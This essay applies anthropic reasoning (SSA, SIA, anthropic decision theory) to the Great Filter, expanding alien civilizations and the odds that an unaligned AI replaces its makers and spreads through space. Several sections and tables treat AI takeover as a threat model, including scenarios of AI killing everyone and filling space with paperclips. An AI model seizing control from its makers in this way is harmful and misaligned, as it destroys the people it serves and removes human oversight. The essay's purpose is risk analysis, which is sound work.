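The second use is more doubtful because it treats our date as typical of when grabby civilizations arise. That makes sense only if others will arise within reach of us. The model describes what expanding civilizations would be like if they exist, but it can't show that they do. Hanson and colleagues also warn that their power law is a poorer approximation if we are among the earliest.

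Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, argue that we should expect space to be either nearly empty of civilizations or nearly full of them. Their model has a fixed number of sites where civilizations can live. If r is the rate at which civilizations appear at empty sites divided by the rate at which they disappear from occupied ones, then the long-run share of occupied sites is r/(1 + r). That share is between 1% and 99% only if r is between about 0.01 and 100. We have no idea what r is, and its possible values could span dozens of powers of ten, so it probably falls outside that range.

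Space could also be partly full because colonists are still spreading through it. Kipping and Lewis reply that colonists would fill a galaxy in less than a billion years, so we would be unlikely to live while that was happening. This is a good objection to the idea that the Milky Way is half settled, but it is less persuasive against the grabby model, in which the universe takes many billions of years to fill and most civilizations like ours arise during that time.

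Kipping and Lewis themselves mention the grabby model as a way out, since we could only have arisen where the expansion had not reached. They add that the model is in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild to me, because the principle allows local differences, and occupied and empty regions would average out over large enough distances.

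### Explanations without expansion

If small stars are barren, our early date is easy to explain without expanding civilizations. This would also explain why we orbit a star like the Sun. A deadline set by expanding civilizations would remove the extra time that small stars have, but small stars would still outnumber stars like ours. If they are as habitable as the Sun, only about one in 20 of the civilizations that arise before the deadline should orbit a star as short-lived as ours.

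The table compares the possibilities using rough figures from Hanson and colleagues' results. The starting probabilities, assumed independent, are 50% that small stars are habitable and 10% that a deadline exists.

| Small stars habitable | Deadline | Chance of a date this early | Chance of a star this short-lived | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1% | 5% | 45% | 0.3% |
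| No | No | 10% | 100% | 45% | 63% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 100% | 5% | 35% |

The probability of a deadline rises from 10% to about 37%, and the probability that small stars are habitable falls from 50% to 2%. If we ignored the type of star we orbit, the probability of a deadline would rise to 50%.

Even 37% is too high a probability for the deadline. The 50% in the third column assumes that the deadline falls at about the present age of the universe, but Hanson and colleagues chose their model's timescale to fit our date. Without using that date, we would have thought a deadline 100 billion or a trillion years from now just as likely. If we gave the deadline a one in five chance of falling near the present, and ignored the small chance of our being this early if it falls later, the 50% would become 10%. A deadline would then explain our date no better than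 barren small stars do, and the probability of a deadline would stay at about 10% instead of rising to 37%.

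## How reasoning from our own existence changes the odds

The argument that humanity is early uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were a random draw from the comparable observers who actually exist. The main alternative, the self-indication assumption (SIA), has us draw instead from all the observers who might have existed, which makes our existence evidence for a universe with many observers like us. The two assumptions can give very different odds that civilizations, or the AIs they build, usually spread through space.

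### Two answers to one coin toss

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu illustrates SIA with a thought experiment from John Leslie and Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number.

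Under SIA, you should be about 99% sure of tails, because you could be any of 1,010 possible people, and 1,000 of them exist only if the coin landed tails. Under SSA, you should stay at 50%, because there would be people whichever way the coin landed, and you were bound to be one of them.

Now you see that your room is number 7. Each outcome puts exactly one person in room 7, so under SIA, heads and tails are equally likely. Under SSA, your chance of getting that room was 1 in 10 after heads but only 1 in 1,000 after tails, so you should now be about 99% sure of heads.

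SSA and SIA differ on what would have happened if you didn't have your evidence. Olson (2020) explains in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that under SSA the draw would have picked a different observer, while under SIA nobody with your evidence would exist.

The main objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists have narrowed their options to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the second theory is a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that he is right. Even if they ran the experiment and got a result a million times more probable on the first theory, he would still favour the second by a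 million to one. Most people find it hard to believe that we could learn so much about physics by counting the observers in a theory.

SSA avoids this conclusion, but it requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Suppose that after heads God also puts chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. If the class excludes chimpanzees, seeing that you are in room 7 still makes you 99% sure of heads. If it includes them, you had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in room 7 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so you should be 50% sure of heads. Nothing in the thought experiment determines whether the class should include chimpanzees.

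Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from the class then picks that person. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to compare its population with that of the United States. The first probability is proportional to the number of Welsh people, and the second is one divided by the size of the class. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the class, so the total population cancels out, which removes the presumptuous philosopher's preference for crowded universes. If Alice adds the rest of the United Kingdom and North America to the class, the formula changes but still concerns Welsh people as a share of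 a larger group.

This helps when we want to estimate shares. It helps less with the coin toss, where Brewer and colleagues' method gives heads a probability of 99% if the reference class excludes the chimpanzees and 50% if it includes them. We would still need to know how large the reference class must be, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

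Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) applied SIA to the Great Filter. Hanson describes her argument in a blog post, *Very Bad News*. In a simple example, there are three equally likely worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonization in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three planets reach it in the third. Three of the five civilizations we might be are in the third world, so SIA raises that world's probability from 1/3 to 3/5.

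With more planets, the shift is much larger. If each world had a million planets and the early filters still let only one through, SIA would make the late filter almost certain. SIA favours a small filter behind us because more civilizations then reach our stage. We know from the empty sky that the whole filter is large, so if the part behind us is small, the part ahead must be large.

Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence of the universe is only weak evidence of danger ahead, because life might hardly ever begin. But under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is strong evidence against that explanation, which leaves late filters to account for most of the silence.

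Hanson had favoured SIA partly because it blocks an older argument for doom. If humanity has vast numbers of descendants, we are among the very first people, which is improbable under SSA. SSA therefore favours a short future, just as it favoured heads after you saw room 7. SIA cancels this shift when two worlds differ only in how many people come later. Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that SIA does not cancel the shift for the Great Filter, because we are also unsure how many civilizations exist at our own stage. In that case, SIA strengthens the argument for a late filter.

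In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace compared SIA and SSA with a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, in which we ask how probable it is that anyone has exactly our experiences. This rule usually agrees with SIA, because someone is more likely to have them in a larger population. She found that all three rules can raise our estimate of the risk ahead, but SSA does so only with some reference classes. According to her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, SSA makes a filter step more likely to be large only if the class includes at least some of the observers on either side of it. A class of only civilizations at our stage would therefore give us no reason to expect a late filter.

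The post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws the objection that we know too much about ourselves for Grace's argument to work. The objection is that the number of other civilizations is irrelevant, because nobody on another planet remembers the history of the Earth. Suppose that an early filter would leave life on one of four planets, and a late filter would leave it on all four. The chance that the Earth has life is then 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late one, so its having life is four times as probable if the filter is late, even though there is only one Earth.

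### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord reach a similar conclusion from their model of expanding civilizations. In the model, human-stage civilizations arise in unoccupied space at a rate γ, a share q of them lead to expansion, and the expansion moves at a fraction v of the speed of light. Expanding civilizations therefore arise at the rate γq, and by Olson and Ord's earlier formula, the share of space still empty today is exp(−γqv³s), where s is a constant.

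SIA multiplies the probability of each combination of γ, q and v by the number of civilizations like ours that would arise under it, counting only those that arise at our date and in empty space. That number is proportional to γ × exp(−γqv³s).

We have little idea what γ is. Olson and Ord treat each power of ten as equally likely across a very wide range, which means that the prior probability density is proportional to 1/γ. The γ from SIA cancels the 1/γ from the prior, leaving exp(−γqv³s). To get the total weight for given values of q and v, we add this up over every possible γ:

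∫₀^∞ exp(−γqv³s) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

Since s is the same in every case, it drops out. SIA therefore reweights each possible value of q by 1/q, whatever we believed about q before, and each possible speed by 1/v³. If expansion is half as fast, each expanding civilization has taken one eighth as much space by any given time, so civilizations like ours can arise eight times as often and still leave the same share of space empty.

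Olson and Ord ask us to imagine hearing two equally convincing lectures, one on why fast spaceflight is impossible and one on what a mature technology could do. Afterwards, we consider top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light equally likely. The self-indication assumption (SIA) then weights these speeds by 1/0.1³ and 1/0.9³, a ratio of 729 to 1, which makes the slower speed about 99.9% likely.

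They regard this as a testable prediction. If SIA is the right rule, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed at a fifth of the speed of light, should meet unexpected obstacles. If much faster craft turn out to be practical, SIA or the model is flawed, and we should discount the low estimate of q. A successful fast probe would be good evidence against the prediction, but a failed project would be only weak evidence for it, since projects often fail for lack of money.

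Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models self-spreading machines that leave the regions they take unable to produce observers like us, and argues that anthropic reasoning implies such expansion does occur. This seems to contradict Olson and Ord's result, but both can be right because they concern different quantities. Olson and Ord's result is about the share of civilizations that expand. SIA can lower that share and still favour a universe where expansion happens, because it also favours a large total number of civilizations. In the model, for a given expansion speed, the likely number of expanding civilizations doesn't depend on q, and a low q just adds civilizations that don't expand.

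### What an empty sky changes

According to Olson's 2020 paper, someone who accepts SIA should expect, before looking, to see 1/v³ − 1 expanding civilizations, where v is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 999 at v = 0.1 and about 0.4 at v = 0.9. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − v³, or 99.9% at the lower speed and 27% at the higher.

A thorough survey that found nothing would therefore count against the slow universe. Let k be the share of visible expanding civilizations that a survey would detect. Olson and Ord show that after the survey finds none, the weight becomes 1/(q[v³ + k(1 − v³)]). When k is zero, the weight is 1/(qv³), the same as before the survey. When k is 1, it is 1/q. The table applies their formula to the two lectures, starting from even credence.

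| Share of visible civilizations the survey would detect | Odds for 0.1 over 0.9 of light speed | Probability of the slower speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 3% | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| 10% | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Olson and Ord leave open how much weight current data should get. The large survey of nearby galaxies by Huang and colleagues could have detected only a few per cent of the visible civilizations, even if they expanded fast. Slow ones are harder to detect because they take up smaller regions, so the lack of detections so far probably reverses less of the shift than the second row suggests.

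A perfect survey removes the shift in v. Before the survey, we knew only that no expanding civilization had reached us, and fast civilizations could have reached us from much farther away than slow ones. The survey shows that none has arisen anywhere in our past light cone. The volume of that region depends on the speed of light, not on how fast civilizations expand, so slow expansion no longer leaves extra room for civilizations like ours.

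A survey would not remove the shift in q, because it can only limit γq, the rate at which expanding civilizations arise. If we halve q and double γ, the sky looks the same, but the universe has twice as many civilizations like ours. SIA gives that universe twice the weight, both before and after the survey. Finding some expanding civilizations would not change this. We could work out their speed from the shape of their regions, but not how many other civilizations never expanded.

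The only observation Olson and Ord find that would cancel the shift in q is successful expansion from Earth. The chance of success is q, and multiplying by q undoes the division by q. We would learn this too late to avoid whatever stops other civilizations.

They also show that the shift applies separately to each independent obstacle. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after surviving, SIA lowers our estimates of both chances. We therefore can't attribute the whole shift to harmless causes, such as a peaceful decision not to expand.

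### Applying the formula to AI

Olson and Ord do not apply their formula to AI takeover. The example below does, using invented numbers. An AI that replaces its makers and spreads counts as expansion here, because such an AI is not part of the Great Filter.

Suppose that AI replaces its makers in 90% of civilizations, and that the other 10% keep control and expand. Then q is 1 if the AIs also expand and 0.1 if they stay at home. SIA favours the second case by ten to one, because if the AIs stay at home, the universe can have ten times as many civilizations at our stage for the same amount of expansion.

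But we can't tell from SIA who does the expanding. If every civilization kept control of its AI, q would also be 1 if they all spread through space, and 0.1 if only one in ten did. The table starts with all four cases equally likely.

| What usually happens | q | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers keep control and expand | 1 | 25% | 4.5% |
| AI replaces 90% of makers and expands | 1 | 25% | 4.5% |
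| AI replaces 90% of makers and stays at home | 0.1 | 25% | 45.5% |
| Makers keep control, but 90% stay at home | 0.1 | 25% | 45.5% |

Reasoning from our own existence leaves the probability that AI usually replaces its makers at 50%. The chance that an AI from Earth replaces us and then expands falls from 22.5% to about 4%, while the chance that one replaces us and does not expand rises from 22.5% to about 41%.

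The result changes if we think AIs are more likely to expand than their makers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI expands if it usually takes over, and a 50% chance that makers expand if they keep control. The probability that AI usually takes over then falls from 50% to about 26%. A commenter on Grace's summary concludes that SIA makes AI less of a concern relative to other existential risks. That is right if the AIs that take over would nearly always expand, but if most of them would stay on a few safe computers, SIA would make takeover more likely.

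SSA can distinguish aligned from unaligned expansion, but the result is hard to trust. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity keeps control and its descendants eventually number 10²⁰, a person drawn at random from everyone who ever lives has only a one in a billion chance of being among the first 100 billion. If an AI kills everyone soon and makes paperclips, the first 100 billion are nearly all the people there will ever be. SSA therefore favours the paperclips by about a billion to one if the reference class is all people past and future. If the class leaves out people who live after expansion begins, nearly all of this effect disappears. If the AI fills space with minds that belong in the class, we would be improbably early in its universe too, and the effect could vanish or reverse. Because the result depends so much on whom we count, it gives us little reason to expect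 an unaligned AI.

### How much depends on the prior

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, but in *SIA won't doom you* he raises two objections to it. The first is that we know roughly how old our galaxy is, so only civilizations that reach our stage at about the same date are in our position. If life took billions of years to get going everywhere, the Galaxy might now be full of civilizations like ours that have not yet had time to spread. SIA would favour such a galaxy, and nothing in it need stop us from expanding.

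Armstrong admits that this case is very unlikely. Civilizations would have to be common now but rare a few million years ago, a short time in the history of a galaxy. Grace replies that her argument requires only that the proportion of early-filter to late-filter worlds stay steady over time. If the filter came late for past civilizations, it probably comes late for ours too.

Armstrong's second objection is that the result depends on which worlds we consider and how likely we thought each one was. He imagines four equally likely worlds, two with early filters and two with late filters. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA raises the probability of each world with more civilizations to 1/3 and lowers the probability of each of the others to 1/6, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. With other starting probabilities, SIA can make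 a late filter less likely. Armstrong concludes that SIA probably still increases the chance of doom slightly.

Grace answers that SIA favours a late filter among worlds of any given size. An early-filter world can have as many civilizations at our stage as a late-filter world only if it starts with more planets. Another commenter asks why a universe with an early filter should be expected to have more planets. There seems to be no reason to expect this, so Armstrong's example shows that a prior can block Grace's conclusion, but not that a reasonable prior would.

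SIA often changes the expected number of civilizations very little. Suppose each planet has a chance p of producing a civilization, and our prior for p has mean μ and variance σ². Updating on our own existence multiplies the mean by 1 + σ²/μ². If p is equally likely to be anything from zero to one in a million, this factor is only 4/3. With Sandberg and colleagues' ranges for how often life begins and how often it becomes intelligent, the factor is about seven.

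However, the odds can change greatly while the expected number of civilizations changes little. Suppose we give equal credence to a universe where every planet produces a civilization and one where only one planet in a trillion does. SIA makes the first a trillion times as likely as the second, but the expected number only doubles, because the first universe already accounted for nearly all of it. Grace's argument is about which universe we are in, so the small change in the expected number does not weaken it.

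The exact strength of Olson and Ord's result depends more directly on the prior for γ. If we spread our credence evenly over the values of γ instead of over powers of ten, high rates get much more weight and the reweighting becomes 1/q². The odds in the AI example would then be a hundred to one instead of ten to one. If we instead think each power of ten is ten times less likely than the one below it, SIA hardly shifts q. Under this prior, the odds in the AI example are about 1.1 to one if the lowest rate we allow is ten billion times smaller than the rate at which expanding civilizations would fill most of space.

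The even spread over powers of ten is a reasonable choice for a product of many unknown factors, but it must have an upper limit. The number of suitable planets limits how often civilizations can arise, and Xu notes that if they were extremely common we should have found some nearby. The weight of 1/q therefore fails for very small q, because the rate needed to compensate would be too high. If we have independent reasons to think civilizations are rare, it fails at larger q too. For example, if γ can't be higher than a tenth of 1/(v³s), SIA favours q = 0.1 over q = 1 by less than 1.1 to one.

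Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) accept that SIA seems to imply the filter is ahead of us, but they think the argument leaves out other observers who would seem to be in our position. As Xu explains, a civilization that had spread through space could simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, and SIA would favour universes where this happens. Expansion could then add more observers like us than it removes, so SIA would no longer imply that civilizations like ours usually fail to expand.

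### Choosing policies instead of probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids the choice between SIA and SSA. It keeps each possible world's ordinary probability and selects the policy that would have the best results if everyone in the same position followed it. Which policy is best depends on what we value as well as on the worlds themselves.

Return to the coin toss, before anyone sees a room number. God offers everyone a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, at a price of x dollars. If everyone buys, ten people each lose x after heads, and a thousand people each gain 1 − x after tails. The expected total gain is:

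½ × 10 × (−x) + ½ × 1,000 × (1 − x) = 500 − 505x

Someone who cares about the total gain should therefore buy at any price below about 99 cents, as if the chance of tails were 99%. Someone who cares about the average gain per person should compare a loss of x after heads with a gain of 1 − x after tails, and buy only below 50 cents. The first person bets like a follower of SIA and the second like a follower of SSA, though both agree that the coin was fair. A commenter on *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* makes a similar point, that the number we should use in a decision can depend on how payoffs add up across copies of a person.

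The same method applies to precautions against AI. Suppose two universes are equally likely. The first has one civilization at our stage, and unaligned AIs there expand. The second has ten such civilizations, and unaligned AIs there stay at home. Suppose also that every civilization adopts a precaution that lowers its chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and that each civilization that keeps control settles its own region of space. Because of the precaution, civilizations settle an average of 0.01 more regions in the first universe and 0.1 more in the second. People who want civilizations to settle as many regions as possible should therefore give the second universe ten times the weight of the first when they decide how much to spend on the precaution. People who care about the share of civilizations that keep control should weight the two equally.

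A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* points out that, for people who value the total, this does not always match SIA. One reason is that a policy can cover civilizations that reason as we do but have a different history, while a strict version of SIA counts only observers with exactly our evidence.

Xu would prefer an approach closer to Armstrong's, because it avoids some self-defeating confusions in this kind of reasoning. It is a good way to decide what to do about AI, and it shows that some disputes over SIA and SSA are about values. But it does not give a new probability that an AI would expand. In the example, both groups still think the two universes are equally likely after choosing their policies.

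## How much one AI would change if others are expanding too

An unaligned AI that spread from Earth might find other civilizations expanding into the same galaxies. It would change nothing in the galaxies a rival reached first. Some of the galaxies the AI reached first would otherwise have gone to a rival that arrived later. Only the remaining galaxies would have stayed empty without the AI, whereas in the paperclip story every galaxy would have.

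### Where two domains meet

Olson works out how two civilizations would divide space if both expand at the same top speed and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they start together, the border is a plane halfway between them. If one starts later, the border is a hyperboloid that curves around the younger one's home. Every point on the border is farther from the older civilization's home than from the younger one's, by the distance the older one had covered when the younger one set out.

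Suppose an AI leaves Earth just as astronomers see a rival begin to spread 3 billion light-years away. If both move at 30% of light speed, the rival's front has already covered 0.9 billion light-years. The AI and the rival each cross half of the remaining gap, so the AI gets about 1 billion light-years in that direction. At 90% of light speed, the front has already covered 2.7 billion light-years, and the AI gets only 150 million.

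The AI can still expand in other directions. If C is half the distance between the two starting points, v is the shared speed as a fraction of light speed, and X is the comoving distance light can still cover (16.7 billion light-years), the AI's final volume is

(π/3)(1 − v)[2v³X³ + 3Cv²X²(1 + v) − C³(1 − v)²(1 + v)].

As the speed v increases, the part in square brackets grows because the AI can travel farther, but the factor 1 − v shrinks towards zero because the rival's head start also grows. The table applies the formula to the rival 3 billion light-years away, using Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies within reach of light.

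| Shared top speed | Galaxies the AI gets with no rival | Galaxies it gets with the rival | Share it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 540 million | 300 million | 55% |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 880 million | 35% |
| 75% | 8.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 16% |
| 90% | 14.6 billion | 940 million | 6% |
| 99% | 19.4 billion | 120 million | 0.6% |

If everyone's maximum expansion speed is already above about 75% of light speed, raising it further leaves the later starter with less volume. A more distant rival would help little, because its light takes longer to reach us, so by the time we see it start, it has had longer to spread. Olson finds that the AI's final volume differs by a factor of only about two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away.

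Two visible rivals could block the AI's expansion in every direction. If both are 3 billion light-years away, this happens at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed when they are 90 degrees apart in the sky, and above 29% when they are on opposite sides.

The same geometry shows how much the AI would take from a single rival. Without the AI, a rival expanding at half the speed of light would eventually have taken about 78% of the AI's 880 million galaxies. The rest would have stayed empty because the rival could never have reached them. At 90% of light speed, the rival would have taken 97%.

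### Estimating rivals that nobody has seen

Astronomers have seen no other expanding civilization, so an estimate of how much one AI would change has to average over the rivals that might exist. In simulations by Hanson and colleagues, civilizations that start late tend to end up with small territories in the gaps between larger, older ones. The room left for an AI from Earth depends on how common those older civilizations are.

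Lukas Finnveden estimated in 2019 how often civilizations that spread between galaxies arise. He combined the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours universes with more observers like us, with the fact that no other civilization has reached the Milky Way. Let f be the share of Earth-like planets that ever produce such a civilization. Finnveden calculates that probes travelling at 80% of light speed could have reached us by now from about N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets. The chance that none of these planets sent any is about e^(−Nf), which practically rules out any f above 10⁻¹⁵.

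Silence alone sets no lower limit on f, but SIA pushes the estimate up. Finnveden's prior makes each power of ten about equally likely among the values of f that matter. SIA cancels this prior, as it did in Olson and Ord's calculation, and leaves only e^(−Nf). The median is then f = ln 2/N, or 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, close to the 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ from Finnveden's full calculation. At that value, we should have expected about 0.7 civilizations to have reached us already, which gives roughly an even chance that none would have.

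Finnveden then simulated the spread of civilizations through a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius, from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it. For each of about 100,000 points, he compared when the first rival would arrive with when a probe leaving Earth now would arrive. At the median f, Earth's probes arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach. The average over all values of f is higher, at 5%, because Earth's probes arrive first in much more of that space when there are fewer rivals.

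On average, others have already taken 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's probes arrive. According to Finnveden's summary, others would later reach about 70% of the rest, so 1.5% of the reachable universe (0.05 × 0.3) would have stayed empty without Earth. His main simulation gives 64% instead of 70%, which raises that share to 1.8%. At 80% of light speed, about 10 billion galaxies are within reach. An AI from Earth would get to about 500 million of them first, and 150 to 180 million of those would otherwise have stayed empty.

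The assumed probe speed hardly affects these shares if probes can refuel along the way. If all probes were twice as fast, eight times as many planets could have sent one here, so the fact that none has arrived would imply an f eight times lower. But the AI could also reach eight times as many planets, so the two changes cancel. The timing of planet formation matters more. The share of Earth's galaxies that others would have taken falls to 49% if habitable planets formed and produced civilizations early, and rises to 81% if they did so late.

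The estimate depends far more on SIA than on these details. Without SIA, Finnveden's starting range implies that we are probably alone, in which case nearly all the galaxies an AI from Earth took would otherwise have stayed empty. He also leaves out universes where fewer than one civilization in 10,000 expands. SIA gives such universes a lot of weight, but an AI from Earth would be unlikely to expand in them either.

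### The same evidence under different assumptions

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compares several ways of reasoning within one model that has eight unknowns. Six determine when and how often civilizations arise, including the number of hard steps, their difficulty and the longest time a planet can stay habitable. The other two are the share of civilizations that expand, which Cook assumes is at least 1%, and how fast they expand, with a median of half the speed of light.

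Cook uses three priors, which differ in their expected number of hard steps. The balanced prior gives about an even chance that a region the size of the observable universe produces fewer than one civilization on average. Cook then updates on when we appeared in the universe's history, the Earth's age and remaining habitable time, and the fact that we see no expanding civilizations. The table gives the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe.

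| Way of reasoning | Few hard steps expected | Balanced prior | Many hard steps expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only observers in civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values the total | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values the average | 70% | 89% | 94% |

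The figures for anthropic decision theory are weights to use in decisions, not probabilities.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours universes where a civilization like ours is typical. Hanson and colleagues used it to argue that expanding civilizations explain why we are early, but Cook gets the opposite result. In his model, barren planets around small stars explain our early arrival more easily than expanding civilizations do. The case for expanding civilizations would be stronger if we were sure that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. Adding that condition to a different set of broad priors gives a 59% credence that we are alone.

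Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth, but they call us early by comparing us with all civilizations. If there were many hard steps and many long-lived planets, our civilization would be very unusual in the larger class, so under SSA our position is evidence against that combination. This is a good objection to using our early date as evidence for rivals, though it doesn't show that there are none.

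People who agree that rivals exist can still expect an AI from Earth to get very different amounts of space. Cook describes a universe that fits our evidence well under SIA, with about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe. A civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the space that light leaving Earth could reach. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory and values the total would give more weight to universes where civilizations like ours get more space. In Cook's example of such a universe, with about 150 expanding civilizations, one from Earth would get 49% of the space it could have had without rivals.

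### What others would recover

If Earth never sent out a civilization, others could take the resources it would have taken. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post by Maxime Riché, draws on both models to estimate what share they would take. The conservative estimate is 64%, from Finnveden, and the best guess is 84%, from Cook.

Both figures assume a form of evidential decision theory, in which a person treats their own choice as evidence about what exact copies of them elsewhere will choose. Universes with more civilizations get more weight because they contain more copies, and they also contain more rivals. Someone who counts only what their own act causes should give the most weight to universes where Earth's civilization has no rivals, since it gets the most galaxies there. Riché finds that, under this second weighting, the claim that other civilizations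 would recover most of the resources is mostly wrong. The 84% therefore reflects a way of weighing possible universes when making a decision and is not a measurement of how crowded space is.

Riché thinks the true figure could be higher, because the Earth will stay habitable for another one or two billion years, and a different species could build a civilization in that time if humanity died out. That is plausible after a pandemic, but less so after an AI takeover, since an AI that stayed on Earth might prevent any successor from arising. The figure could also be lower, because stars keep burning fuel until a later civilization reaches them.

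*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces Riché's series, pairs this claim with the claim that a civilization from Earth would do about as much good with its resources as others would. If both are true, it matters less whether anything from Earth spreads through space and more whether what spreads is aligned.

### Paperclips compared with aliens

Suppose an empty galaxy is worth 0, a galaxy that the AI uses is worth u, and one that others use is worth a. If others would have taken a share q of the AI's galaxies, each galaxy it takes changes the total value by u − qa, on average. With Finnveden's q of 0.64, an AI that makes worthless paperclips lowers the total by 0.64 per galaxy if the others' galaxies would have been worth 1. If the others would have filled theirs with suffering worth −1, the same AI raises the total by 0.64 per galaxy. An AI whose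 galaxies are worth 0.5 each still lowers the total by 0.14 per galaxy if the others' would have been worth 1, because it creates 0.5 but prevents an average of 0.64.

This calculation compares a future where an AI expands to one where nothing leaves Earth. If the alternative is instead an aligned AI that would take the same galaxies, the others lose the same amount either way, so q drops out. The difference then depends on how much better the aligned AI would use each galaxy. The others still reduce the total at stake, since they leave fewer galaxies for either AI to take.

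Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. An AI can have goals its makers would reject and still fill its galaxies with things other people would be glad to see. It can also have experiences that matter morally while pursuing something worthless, so we can't determine u just by finding out whether the AI is conscious.

Soares expects an AI built with anything like today's methods to leave its galaxies a wasteland by default, and he thinks a random alien species would probably do far better with them. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens, so he expects them to share more with each other than with an AI trained to be good at tasks its developers chose. He is also about 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He calls his numbers rough and off-the-cuff.

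His argument from evolution is reasonable, but shared concerns can also make aliens worse. Paperclips hurt nobody, while a species that knows suffering might create a lot of it. Soares accepts that overlap with our values could make aliens better or worse, and guesses that it helps on balance. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that space colonization by aliens or by an uncontrolled AI may be worse than colonization by humanity's descendants, but that leaves open whether the aliens or the AI would be worse.

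Some of the rivals may be unaligned AIs too. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with one. If those AIs expand as often as the surviving species but make nothing of value, the average value of a rival's galaxy falls to about 0.67, counting each survivor's galaxy as 1. A paperclip maximizer from Earth would then do about 0.43 units of harm per galaxy instead of 0.64.

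These figures also depend on neighbours leaving each other alone. Finnveden estimates that in about 1.7% of the reachable universe, expansion from Earth would raise the number of civilizations that ever arrive from one to two. An AI from Earth could start a conflict there that would not otherwise happen. Soares expects civilizations with mature technology to trade rather than fight, because neither could easily destroy the other. If he is wrong, an AI could do more harm by fighting at its borders than by taking galaxies that others would have reached later.

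## Whether we are where we seem to be in history

If people or other minds eventually fill many galaxies, nearly everyone who ever lives will be born after the expansion begins. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10³⁰ observers are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen observer would be one of those 100 billion is about one in 10¹⁹. One response is that such a large future is unlikely to happen. Another is that we are in a simulation of the start of history. A third is that we are at the actual start, which would give us an influence over the future that almost nobody else will have. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks we would need unusually strong evidence to believe that.

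### The doomsday argument

Carter thought of the doomsday argument but never published it, according to *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (Bostrom and Ćirković). The philosopher John Leslie developed it at length. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) works through a simple version. Suppose about 60 billion people have been born, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), any particular early place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1% chance should therefore raise that to 91%.

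The next table applies the argument to AI, starting with four equally likely futures and assuming that AIs do not count as observers.

| What happens | Observers still to come | Probability before | After SSA | After SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and stays at home | None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| An AI kills everyone and fills space with paperclips | None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
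| An AI kills everyone and fills space with minds | 10³⁰ | 25% | Almost 0 | 25% |
| People keep control and their descendants fill space | 10³⁰ | 25% | Almost 0 | 25% |

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours a future with no further observers over one with 10³⁰ more by 10¹⁹ to one. But it gives no reason to expect an AI to expand, because a universe full of paperclips has as many observers as one in which the AI never leaves Earth.

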